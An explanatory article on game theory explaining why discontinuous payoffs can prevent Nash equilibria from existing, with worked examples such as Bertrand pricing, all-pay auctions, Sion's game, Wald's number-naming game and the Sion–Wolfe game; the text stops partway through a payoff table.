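# Games with discontinuous payoffs: why Nash equilibria can fail to exist, and the case for coarse correlated equilibrium

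## Games, equilibria and payoffs that jump

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one per participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The classic theorems that such an equilibrium exists assume that payoffs change gradually, so that a slightly different choice brings a slightly different result. Many ordinary situations violate this assumption. A shop that prices a cent below its only rival takes all the customers, and a bidder who offers a cent more than the next-highest bidder takes the whole prize. Economists call such games discontinuous, and some of them have no Nash equilibrium, even when the participants may choose at random.

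### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game has a finite set of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A profile lists one strategy for each player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. Players choose without seeing the others' choices and without making binding agreements.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows why randomising matters. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the row player wins 1 from the column player; if they differ, the column player wins 1 from the row player. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

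| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A pure strategy is a single choice, here heads or tails. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because one player has always lost and would do better by turning their coin over. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Each player draws from their distribution independently of the other, and players compare expected payoffs. Suppose the column player lays heads with probability q. The row player expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Unless q is one half, one of these is larger and the row player should choose it every time, which the column player could then exploit. When both players mix half and half, neither can gain by changing strategy. Manea (2016) notes in *Game Theory* that this is the game's only equilibrium.

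A strategy profile σ* is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(σ*) ≥ uᵢ(s, σ*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure strategy s available to that player, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ*₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies. Checking pure deviations is enough because the payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed all of them.

An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, relaxes this by allowing each player to gain at most ε from changing only their own strategy. Suppose the row player plays heads 55 percent of the time and the column player plays each side half the time. The column player could raise their expected payoff from 0 to 0.1 per round by always playing tails, and the row player has nothing to gain by changing. The profile is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium.

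### What Nash and Glicksberg proved

John Nash showed that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The first proof, in Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), takes about a page. One profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a profile under a few conditions. Every profile must have a counter, and any blend of two best replies must also be a best reply. Finally, if each profile in one convergent sequence counters the corresponding profile in another, the limit of the first sequence must counter the limit of the second.

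Matching pennies shows the mechanism. The row player's best reply is tails if the column player plays heads less than half the time, and heads if the column player plays heads more than half the time. At exactly half, every mixture is a best reply, so the row player's best replies form an unbroken path. The column player's best replies also form an unbroken path, and the two paths have to cross at an equilibrium.

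In a finite game the conditions always hold. An expected payoff is a sum of the numbers in the payoff table, each weighted by a product of probabilities, so it varies continuously with those probabilities, whatever the numbers are.

Prices, bids and locations come from a continuum, though, and the standard tool for such games is the extension of Nash's theorem in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952). It guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's set of pure strategies is compact and every payoff is a continuous function of the whole strategy profile. A mixed strategy can now be a distribution over, say, all prices from 0 to 10. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its endpoints. The interval [0,1] is compact, but the same interval without its right-hand end is not, and neither is the set of all whole numbers.

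Without compact strategy sets, a player may have no best reply. If a player earns x for choosing a number x below 1, for example, every choice is worse than some larger one. In a game from MIT slides, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. However a player spreads probability over the whole numbers, nearly all of it lies below some very large number, which the opponent can name to win almost every time. Each player can always do this to the other, so the game lacks even a rough approximate equilibrium.

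Continuity and compactness guarantee that a best reply exists, because a continuous function on a compact set always reaches its maximum. Continuity also ensures that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the others' strategies. Sadler proves this by contradiction in *Networks Introduction*. Suppose the others' strategies converge, and so do a player's best replies to them. If the limiting reply were not a best reply to the limiting strategies, some alternative would do strictly better. By continuity, that alternative would also beat the player's replies shortly before the limit, but those replies were assumed to be optimal.

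As Manea sets out, a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if its strategy sets are compact and convex (containing every point between any two of their points), its payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy. A payoff is quasiconcave if it never falls and then rises again as the player varies their own strategy. Formally, f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ min(f(x), f(y)) for all strategies x and y and every t between 0 and 1. The payoff −(x − 3)² is quasiconcave because it rises until x = 3 and falls afterwards, but (x − 3)² is not, because it falls from 9 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 3 and is back at 9 by x = 6. Nash's theorem is the special case in which the players' strategies are the mixed strategies of a finite game.

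### Where jumps come from

A payoff is discontinuous if it jumps when some player's strategy changes by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, suppose a player can pick any x from 0 to 1 and earns x, except that picking exactly 1 earns 0. The player has no best choice, even though the strategy set is compact, because any x below 1 earns less than a slightly larger x that is still below 1.

An upper semicontinuous function may jump up at a limit point but never down. A payoff of 0 for every x below 1 and 5 at x = 1 is upper semicontinuous. The payoff in the last paragraph is not, because it rises towards 1 and then drops at the limit. An upper semicontinuous payoff on a compact set always has a maximum, so a player whose payoff has only upward jumps still has a best reply. This does not guarantee that a limit of best replies is itself a best reply to the limit of the other players' strategies.

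In price competition, a jump in payoffs can leave a seller with no best reply. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, splitting evenly at a tie. If the rival charges 5.00, a seller earns nothing at 5.01, 250 at 5.00 and 499 at 4.99. Revenue approaches 500 as the price rises toward 5.00, then drops to 250 at the tie, so no price is a best reply to 5.00. Maskin wrote in *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms* (1986) that payoffs in such markets are "inherently discontinuous", since the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. The model goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883.

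Auctions have nearly the same structure. A bidder who values an object at 12 and faces a rival bid of 10 earns nothing by bidding 9.99. A bid of 10 earns 1 on average if a coin toss settles ties, and a bid of 10.01 earns 1.99. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) adds the example of elections, where a candidate's payoff jumps when a small shift in policy position pushes the vote count past the winning threshold.

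Fixed costs, which Reny also lists, cause a milder discontinuity. A firm that must spend 100 to start production loses about 100 if it produces a tiny quantity and nothing if it produces none. Its payoff jumps up at zero output, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the firm's own output and the firm still has a best choice.

The jump in Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of location choice is more surprising, because the model seems at first to smooth it away. According to *Hotelling's Law*, economists of the time thought competition between two sellers was fragile, because a small price cut would capture the entire market. Hotelling spread the customers along a line and made them pay for travel, so that a slightly lower price wins over only the customers near the midpoint. The profit formula reproduced in *Hotelling Model* shows where a jump remains. Suppose 10 units of demand are spread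 evenly along a line of length 10, with sellers at points 4 and 6 and a travel cost of 1 per unit of distance. The second seller charges 5. If the first seller charges 3, it serves everyone from its own end of the line to the second seller, which is 6 units of demand, and earns 18. If it charges slightly less than 3, the 4 units of demand beyond the second seller also switch, all at once, because those customers must pass the second shop to reach the first and so face the same price comparison. Profit jumps from 18 to almost 30. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse used the model to show that no equilibrium in prices exists when the two sellers are too close together.

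Hotelling applied the same reasoning to political parties, arguing that they make their platforms as alike as they can. Simon (1987) later obtained existence results for the location game with many firms rather than two.

Because payoffs jump in all the settings on Reny's list, the theorems of Nash and Glicksberg do not guarantee an equilibrium, though one may still exist. If Bertrand's two sellers have the same constant cost per unit, both charging that cost is an equilibrium, because a seller who charged less would sell at a loss and one who charged more would sell nothing. Francis Edgeworth's variant, in which each firm can produce only up to a fixed capacity, may have no equilibrium in prices, as Maskin recounts. Both models have the same sort of jump, so a jump alone does not determine whether an equilibrium exists, and economists have had to look for finer conditions that do.

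### Zero-sum games and their values

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies, and a single payoff u, what player 2 pays player 1, describes everything. Two numbers bound what the players can hope for. The lower value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, against anything player 2 does:

lower value = sup over player 1's strategies of (inf over player 2's strategies of u).

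The upper value is the lowest level to which player 2 can hold player 1:

upper value = inf over player 2's strategies of (sup over player 1's strategies of u).

Here sup and inf are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which replace "maximum" and "minimum" where a best choice may not exist. The lower value never exceeds the upper one, and if the two coincide the game has a value. In matching pennies with pure strategies only, they are −1 and 1. With mixed strategies both are 0. (Readers who go back to Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, will find the terms "upper value" and "lower value" there in another sense, for a player's highest and lowest payoff across the equilibria of a game.)

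Nash remarked in 1950 that, for finite zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the existence of a value. Glicksberg derived the existence of a value for continuous payoffs on compact sets from the equilibrium theorem. Outside those conditions, a game can have a value but no equilibrium. Suppose player 1 picks a number x below 1 and player 2, who has no choices, pays x to player 1. The value is 1, but no exact equilibrium exists. Picking 0.99 gives a 0.01-equilibrium, and picking a number closer to 1 gives a better approximation.

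A zero-sum game from Maurice Sion in 1958, which Reny describes, shows that a little discontinuity is enough to open a gap between the upper and lower values in pure strategies. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both from the interval [0,1]. Player 1 wins 1 if x = 0 and y ≤ 1/2, or if x = 1 and y > 1/2, and otherwise wins nothing. For every y some x wins, so the upper value is 1, and for every x some y prevents a win, so the lower value is 0. The strategy sets are compact, the payoffs are quasiconcave, and best replies always exist, but a limit of best replies need not be a best reply. As y falls towards 1/2, player 1's best reply stays at x = 1, but at y = 1/2 it is x = 0. Mixed strategies close the gap here. Player 1 can choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 can choose 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, and the value is 1/2.

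### Existence, computation and play

Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it is a separate problem. In his 1951 paper, Nash solved a three-player poker game with one-card hands and only two kinds of card. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. This number is irrational, so it cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. Nash expected that much more complicated games could be solved only by approximate computation. A proof that an equilibrium exists does not establish how much work it takes to approximate one.

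Nash equilibrium assumes, as Manea points out, that each player holds correct beliefs about the others' strategies and replies optimally to them. Players who start with wrong beliefs and adjust may never reach an equilibrium, and a rule from Nash's second proof shows the difficulty. For every pure strategy that would have earned more than their current payoff, each player adds the difference to that strategy's weight, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that the rule leaves unchanged, and Nash used it only to prove that such profiles exist. It does badly as a description of behaviour. If the row player in matching pennies starts at 60 percent heads and the column player at 50, and both apply the rule three times, they end up at about 39 and 36 percent, further from the half-and-half equilibrium than they began. Some learning rules have firm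 guarantees whatever the other players do, but in general they guarantee only a looser solution, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on one another.

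## Games with no equilibrium in pure strategies

A game can lack a pure equilibrium even when players always have best replies, because no combination of strategies makes each one a best reply to the others. Matching pennies is an example. A game can also lack a pure equilibrium because some player has no best reply. This happens when the player wants to choose just below or just above some number and can always get closer to it. The first problem occurs in Sion's game, the second in price competition between firms with unequal costs, and both in the all-pay auction. All three games have an equilibrium when players can randomise, but some other games do not.

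### Chases and missing best replies

Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, separates the two causes by asking whether the problem would remain with only one player. A single player who earns x for picking a number x below 1 has no best choice. Rasmusen calls this gap a technical problem because adding the endpoint to the strategy set solves it. When payoffs jump, including the endpoint may not be enough. The seller facing a rival price of 5.00 could charge 5.00 and still had no best reply.

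A game with two or more players can lack a pure equilibrium even when its payoffs are continuous. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and player 1 pays player 2 the square of the distance between the numbers. Player 1's best reply is to copy player 2. Player 2's best reply is the end of the interval further from player 1's number, so it switches from 1 to 0 as that number passes 1/2. In no pair of numbers is each a best reply to the other. Because the payoffs are continuous, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In one, player 1 picks 1/2 and player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1.

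Player 2's best reply leaps because player 2's payoff has two separate peaks, and a small change by player 1 alters which peak is higher. Rasmusen gives this as one source of leaping best replies and a discontinuous payoff as another. He groups discontinuous payoffs with the chases, in which every player has a best reply, but a discontinuity can also leave a player without one, as in the seller's problem.

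Restricting players to whole cents up to some limit helps show why a game has no pure equilibrium. Every player then has a best reply, because a finite set of payoffs has a largest element. If the restricted game has a pure equilibrium, missing best replies were the only obstacle in the original game. If it has none, best replies also cycle, with each player's change giving another a reason to change.

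### Sion's game

In Sion's zero-sum game, player 1 picks x₁ and player 2 picks x₂, both from 0 to 1. Although both players have infinitely many choices, only a few differences between them matter, so a small table can hold all of player 1's payoffs:

| | x₂ at most 1/2 | x₂ above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **x₁ strictly between 0 and 1** | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 0 | 1 |

No cell is an equilibrium. Where player 1 gets 0, they could get 1 by moving to one end of the interval. Where player 1 gets 1, player 2 can avoid the loss by moving to the other side of 1/2. Rounding the numbers to two decimal places would not change this, so the only cause is that one player always gains by moving.

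In *On General Minimax Theorems*, Sion (1958) used a version of this game with the players' roles swapped to test the limits of a theorem. The theorem says that a zero-sum game has a value in pure strategies if both strategy sets are compact and convex and player 1's payoff behaves well in each strategy. In x₁, the payoff must be quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous. In x₂, it must never rise and then fall, and it must be lower semicontinuous, which means that it may jump down at a limit point but never up. Reny points out that the game breaks only the last of these requirements, and only at one point. When x₁ = 0, player 1's payoff is 0 as x₂ falls towards 1/2, but 1 at exactly 1/2.

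If the payoff at that one point were 0 instead of 1, player 2 could pick 1/2 and lose nothing whatever player 1 did, so any profile with x₂ = 1/2 would be a pure equilibrium.

In the original game, player 2 has no such safe choice, and the players need the half-and-half mixtures that give the game its value of 1/2. When player 1 mixes 0 and 1, exactly one of the two wins against any number, so player 2's expected loss is at least 1/2. When player 2 mixes 1/4 and 3/4, player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 at either end of the interval and 0 in between. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the mixtures form an equilibrium.

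Player 2 could also use numbers other than 1/4 and 3/4, for example by picking uniformly from 0 to 1, as long as the chance of picking a number at or below 1/2 is exactly one half. If that chance were larger, player 1 would always pick 0, and if it were smaller, player 1 would always pick 1.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins the prize, but every bidder pays their bid. Economists use it to model lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion, where the losers do not get their money or effort back. Suppose two bidders each value the prize at 1 and may bid any amount from 0 upwards, and a coin toss settles ties. A bidder who bids x gets 1 − x from winning and −x from losing, and expects 1/2 − x from a tie.

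Every pair of definite bids gives somebody a reason to change:

- If the bids differ, the higher bidder could bid halfway between the two, still win and pay less.
- If the bids are equal and below 1, either bidder could bid slightly more and win for certain. With both at 0.30, each expects 0.20, but a bid of 0.31 would earn 0.69.
- If the bids are equal and at least 1, each bidder expects to lose at least 1/2 and would do better to bid 0.

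A bidder has no best reply to any rival bid below 1, because any bid above it could be lowered slightly and still win. If bids must be in whole cents, best replies exist, but there is still no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best reply to 0 is 0.01, the best reply to 0.01 is 0.02, and so on up to 0.99. Against 0.99, the other bidder can do no better than bid 0, to which the best reply is again 0.01.

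The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each bidder draws a bid uniformly from 0 to 1. Against such a rival, a bid of x in that range wins the prize, worth 1, with probability x and costs x whether it wins or loses, so its expected payoff is x − x = 0. A bid above 1 wins for certain but costs more than the prize. Every bid from 0 to 1 is therefore a best reply, and so is drawing one uniformly. The jump in payoffs at a tie no longer matters, because ties have probability zero and the chance of winning rises smoothly with the bid.

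The distribution is uniform because all the strategies that a player mixes in equilibrium must earn the same expected payoff; otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. Let F(x) be the probability that the rival bids at most x. When ties have probability zero, a bid of x earns F(x) − x on average. A bid close to 0 almost never wins and costs almost nothing, so the common payoff must be 0, which gives F(x) = x. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, showed that this is the only equilibrium for two bidders who value the prize equally. Each bids 1/2 on average, so their expected total spending equals the value of the prize.

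Baye and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria with three equal bidders, where earlier work had found only a finite number. In the symmetric one, each bids at most x with probability √x, so a bid of x beats both rivals with probability √x · √x = x, as before. In another, one bidder bids 0 half the time and otherwise bids only above 1/4, while the other two bid more aggressively below 1/4 than in the symmetric equilibrium. In all these equilibria, each bidder's expected payoff is 0 and the bids add up to 1 on average.

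Both bidders randomise in equilibrium, but the one who values the prize more still has an advantage, with an expected payoff equal to the difference between the two valuations. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 1/2 to bidder 2. In the only equilibrium, bidder 1 bids uniformly from 0 to 1/2, while bidder 2 bids 0 half the time and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. Bidder 1 wins with probability 1/2 + x by bidding any positive x up to 1/2, so bidder 1's expected payoff is 1/2 + x − x = 1/2. Bidder 2 wins with probability 2x by bidding x, so bidder 2's expected payoff is (1/2)(2x) − x = 0.

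### Price competition with unequal costs

The low-cost seller in a price war has a similar advantage. Suppose firm 1 can supply a good at no cost, firm 2 at a cost of 1/2, and a single buyer will pay up to 1. The buyer buys at the lower price and tosses a coin if the prices are equal.

No pair of definite prices is an equilibrium. If both exceed 1, nobody sells, and either firm could charge 1 and make a sale. The remaining possibilities depend on which firm is cheaper:

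- If firm 1 is cheaper and charges less than 1, it could charge slightly more and keep the buyer. If it charges exactly 1, firm 2 could charge 0.90 and earn 0.40.
- If firm 2 is cheaper and charges less than 1/2, it sells at a loss and would do better by charging more than firm 1. If it charges 1/2 or more, firm 1 earns nothing but could earn 0.40 by charging 0.40.
- If the prices are equal and above 0, firm 1 could charge slightly less and sell for certain instead of half the time. If both are 0, firm 2 expects to lose 1/4.

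Economists expect firm 1 to sell at a price of 1/2, the point at which firm 2 can no longer profitably undercut it. The tie prevents this from being an equilibrium. If both firms charge 1/2, firm 1 sells only half the time and wants to charge slightly less, but there is no best price just below 1/2. If prices must be in whole cents, it is an equilibrium for firm 1 to charge 0.49 and firm 2 to charge 0.50. Firm 1 would earn only 0.25 by matching firm 2's price and nothing by charging more, and firm 2 can win the buyer only at a loss.

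Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, criticized textbooks for relying on such devices. Some restrict prices to a grid, and some use the limit of approximate equilibria. With unrestricted prices, 0.49 and 0.50 form a 0.01-equilibrium, because firm 1 could gain less than a cent by raising its price. Others award ties to the low-cost firm, which makes both firms charging 1/2 an exact equilibrium but changes the rules. Blume showed that the original game already has an exact equilibrium with the expected outcome, which makes such fudging "both unnecessary and misleading".

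In Blume's construction, the low-cost firm charges the rival's cost and the high-cost firm chooses at random from a small range of prices starting at that cost. Blume assumed that demand falls smoothly as the price rises, whereas a single buyer's demand is constant up to a price of 1 and zero above it, so we must check the example separately. Let firm 1 charge 1/2 and let firm 2 choose uniformly from 1/2 to 3/4.

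Firm 2 cannot earn more than 0. Above 1/2 it never sells, at 1/2 it sells half the time at cost, and below 1/2 it sells at a loss. Firm 1 earns 1/2, because firm 2's price is higher than 1/2 with probability 1. At a lower price p, firm 1 would earn only p. At a price p between 1/2 and 3/4, firm 2's price would be higher with probability (3/4 − p)/(1/4) = 3 − 4p, so firm 1 would expect to earn p(3 − 4p), which falls steadily from 1/2 at p = 1/2 to 0 at p = 3/4. Above 3/4 firm 1 never sells. So 1/2 is its best price, and the profile is an exact equilibrium.

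The equilibrium holds because firm 1 cannot predict firm 2's price. If firm 2 always charged 0.60, firm 1 would want to charge just below 0.60. But firm 2 randomizes over the whole range. If firm 1 raises its price from 1/2 by a small amount d, it gains d if the buyer stays, but it loses the buyer with probability 4d. Since the lost sale is worth about 1/2, the expected loss is about 2d, twice the gain.

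Price competition with unequal costs has no exact equilibrium in pure strategies, but Blume constructs one in which each firm uses an ordinary pure or mixed strategy and the buyer still splits ties evenly. Research on discontinuous games still sometimes lists this game among those that have approximate equilibria but no exact one, which is correct only for pure strategies.

There are other equilibria, some with lower prices. For example, firm 1 could charge 0.40 while firm 2 chooses its price uniformly from 0.40 to 0.50. Firm 2 never sells, so it loses nothing by pricing below its cost. But any price below its cost is weakly dominated by a price of 1/2, which never earns less and earns more if firm 1 charges more than expected. *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria* (Kartik, 2010) proves that if neither firm uses weakly dominated strategies, firm 1 always sells to the whole market at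 firm 2's cost. Kartik's assumptions hold in the one-buyer example, so the buyer must pay 1/2 in any equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies. *Further results on the Bertrand game with different marginal costs* (de Nijs, 2012) reaches the same outcome by a different construction and proposes a way to select one of the equilibria. With equal costs, by contrast, the pure equilibrium in which both firms charge cost relies on weakly dominated strategies.

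One can object that firm 2 has no reason to randomise, since it earns 0 at any price from 1/2 upwards. Rasmusen similarly notes that in mixed equilibria generally, players are indifferent between the strategies they mix, yet a slight change in the mixture can destroy the equilibrium. He adds that players need not actually randomise, as long as their choices look random to others. On that reading, Blume's equilibrium requires only that firm 1 be uncertain about firm 2's price. Firm 1's beliefs can also be somewhat wrong, since it would still strictly prefer to charge 1/2 if firm 2's range extended to any price up to 1, instead of 3/4. In the all-pay auction, by contrast, a bidder stays indifferent across all bids only if the rival's distribution is exactly uniform.

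Laboratory evidence in *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs* (2012) supports the Nash predictions for sellers of identical goods whose unit costs differ.

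## Games with no equilibrium even in mixed strategies

Blume's price game has an exact equilibrium because the high-cost firm loses nothing by choosing its price at random, and its randomising gives the low-cost firm a best price. If the rival would lose by randomising, a game may have no exact equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Some of these games still have ε-equilibria for every positive ε. In others, whatever the players do, one of them could gain at least some fixed amount by changing strategy.

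### A location game with only approximate equilibria

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes a location game whose payoffs jump at a single point. Customers are spread evenly along a street that runs from 0 to 1, and each buys from the nearer of two sellers. Seller 1 can choose any position from 0 to 0.8, and seller 2 any position from 0.8 to 1, because of their licences. Each seller's payoff is its share of the customers. If seller 1 stands at x and seller 2 stands further right, at y, seller 1 serves everyone up to the midpoint, a share of (x + y)/2, and seller 2 serves the rest. The sellers can meet only at 0.8, where they split the customers evenly.

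Seller 2 earns more at 0.8 than at any other position, whatever seller 1 does, so 0.8 is strictly dominant. If seller 1 is further left, moving right from 0.8 shifts the midpoint between them to the right and loses seller 2 customers. If seller 1 is also at 0.8, seller 2 gets half the customers by staying and less than a fifth by moving. Putting any probability on other positions would lower seller 2's expected payoff, so in every equilibrium, pure or mixed, seller 2 stands at 0.8 with certainty.

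Seller 1 then has no best reply. If the rival is at 0.8, a position x below 0.8 gives seller 1 a share of 0.4 + x/2, which is 0.795 at x = 0.79 and 0.7995 at x = 0.799. The share approaches 0.8 as x approaches 0.8, but drops to 0.5 at x = 0.8. Randomising does not help, because any mixture of positions gives an average share below 0.8, and some single position just below 0.8 gives a larger share.

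Approximate equilibria are easy to find. If seller 1 stands at 0.79 and seller 2 at 0.8, seller 1 could gain less than 0.005 by moving and seller 2 could gain nothing. Moving seller 1 closer to 0.8 makes the possible gain arbitrarily small. If the sellers had to stand at multiples of 0.01, these positions would form an exact equilibrium, so only the lack of a best reply prevents one in the original game.

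The approximate equilibria still do not lead to an exact one. As seller 1 moves closer to seller 2, the shares approach 0.8 and 0.2 and both positions approach 0.8, but if both sellers were at 0.8, each would get 0.5. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to lost information, since the limiting positions no longer show that seller 1 was slightly to the left. They would preserve this information by widening the definition of a mixed strategy so that a player can be "just under" a number. The missing equilibrium matters little here for predicting the outcome, because in every close approximate equilibrium seller 1 stands just short of 0.8 and serves nearly 80 percent of the customers.

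### Naming the largest number

The game that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. It is the game from the MIT slides, in which two players each name a whole number and the player with the smaller number pays 1 to the other. Nobody pays after a tie. Suppose player 1 tosses a coin until it lands heads and names the number of tosses. Player 1 could then name any positive whole number, but player 2 can name 11 and win more than 99.9 percent of the time.

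Player 2 can do the same against any mixed strategy, so player 1 cannot guarantee more than −1, which is the lower value. By the same reasoning with the players exchanged, the upper value is 1.

Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the gap between the lower and upper values as the advantage of knowing the opponent's strategy before choosing one's own. In a finite zero-sum game this advantage disappears when the players can randomise, because the two values then coincide. In Wald's game the advantage is as large as possible, since a player who knows the other's mixed strategy can win almost every time.

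Part of the trouble is that the set of whole numbers is not compact. If player 1 alone could also name infinity, and infinity beat every whole number, player 1 would always win and the game would have a value of 1. But a compact strategy set does not guarantee an equilibrium if the payoffs jump at its end. According to *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, the mathematician Jean Ville gave an example in 1938 in which players try to outbid each other with numbers from 0 to 1, but a bid of exactly 1 is worse than some other bid whatever the rival does. Each player therefore wants to bid closer to 1 than the rival without reaching it, as in Wald's game with 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on in place of 1, 2, 3.

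Holzman proved that a win-lose game, which always ends with one winner and one loser, has a value in mixed strategies if it does not contain this pattern. So does every smaller game made by removing some of its strategies. The pattern consists of an infinite list of strategies for each player, ordered so that player 1's nth strategy beats the first n strategies on player 2's list and loses to the rest.

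Sion's game is a win-lose game and passes this test. Player 2's numbers fall into two kinds, those at most 1/2 and those above 1/2, and numbers of the same kind give the same result against any choice by player 1. Two kinds are too few for an infinite list in which every strategy behaves differently, so the game must have a value, which is 1/2. A game that fails the test can still have a value as a whole. Wald's game with infinity added for player 1 still contains the lists, but it has a value because player 1 can always win by choosing infinity.

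### Values and approximate equilibria

Tijs showed in 1977 that a two-player zero-sum game has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, as *Finite Approximations* reports. One can prove this with a quantity that Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, calls the gap function. Let player 1 use the mixed strategy σ₁ and player 2 use σ₂, and let u be the expected payment from player 2 to player 1. The gap function is the most that player 1 could get against σ₂, minus the least to which player 2 could hold player 1 against σ₁:

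φ(σ₁, σ₂) = sup u(·, σ₂) − inf u(σ₁, ·)

Adding and subtracting the actual payoff u(σ₁, σ₂) splits it into two parts:

φ(σ₁, σ₂) = [sup u(·, σ₂) − u(σ₁, σ₂)] + [u(σ₁, σ₂) − inf u(σ₁, ·)]

The left-hand bracket is what player 1 could gain by changing strategy, and the right-hand bracket is what player 2 could gain. The gap function is therefore the sum of the two possible gains.

The upper value is the infimum of sup u(·, σ₂) over player 2's strategies, and the lower value is the supremum of inf u(σ₁, ·) over player 1's. In any profile (σ₁, σ₂), the players' possible gains from deviating add up to sup u(·, σ₂) − inf u(σ₁, ·), which is at least the upper value minus the lower value. If the game has no value, this difference is positive, and in every profile at least one player could gain half of it or more. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε smaller than half the difference.

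Suppose instead that the game has a value. Each player can then choose a strategy that comes within ε/2 of guaranteeing the value. Against these strategies, player 1 can get at most ε/2 more than the value, and player 2 can push the payoff at most ε/2 below it. The players' gains from switching strategies therefore add up to at most ε, so neither can gain more than ε.

The location game fits this result even though its payoffs add up to 1, because subtracting a half from each seller's payoff makes it a zero-sum game without changing anyone's incentives. In the original units, its value is 0.8. Seller 1 can guarantee almost that share by standing just short of 0.8, and seller 2 can keep seller 1 below it by standing at 0.8.

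In Wald's game the lower and upper values differ by 2, so in every profile one of the players could gain at least 1. If both players always name 1, they tie, and each could gain exactly 1 by naming a larger number, so no profile comes closer to an equilibrium.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game that has no value, even though both players choose from the interval [0,1] and the payoff is always one of three numbers. Unlike Ville's example, it has a natural interpretation. As Khan and colleagues recount, it is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide troops among battlefields.

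Each player has one unit of troops to divide between two battlefields. Player 2 also has half a unit fixed at the second battlefield. Player 1 sends x to the first battlefield and 1 − x to the second, while player 2 sends y and 1 − y. The larger force wins each battlefield.

Player 2 wins the first battlefield if y is larger than x. At the second, player 2 has 3/2 − y, including the stationed troops, against player 1's 1 − x, so player 2 wins there if y is smaller than x + 1/2. If player 1 sends 0.3 to the first battlefield, for example, player 2 can send 0.6 there and win both, with 0.6 against 0.3 at the first and 0.9 against 0.7 at the second. Player 1 can win at most one battlefield, because winning both would require y to be smaller than x and larger than x + 1/2.

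Each commander scores 1 for a battlefield won and −1 for one lost. Player 1's total is then −2 if player 2 wins both and 0 if each wins one, and Sion and Wolfe added 1 to centre the numbers. Player 1's payoff u(x, y) becomes:

- −1 if y is strictly between x and x + 1/2, so that player 2 wins both battlefields
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2, so that the forces tie somewhere
- 1 otherwise

With pure strategies the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. Player 1 can guarantee 0 by choosing 1, but if player 1 chooses any smaller number, player 2 can win both battlefields. Whatever number player 2 chooses, player 1 can get 1 by answering with 0 if player 2 chose 1, and with 1 otherwise. Randomising narrows the gap between the two values but does not close it.

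Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The table shows player 1's payoff from each of these numbers against every possible choice by player 2.

| | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1/2 | y = 1/2 | 1/2 < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x = 1/2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

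Player 2 can keep player 1's expected payoff at or below 3/7 by choosing 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. The payoffs below are again player 1's.

| | x = 0 | 0 < x < 1/4 | x = 1/4 | 1/4 < x < 1/2 | x = 1/2 | 1/2 < x < 1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 1/4** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **y = 1/2** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
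| **y = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
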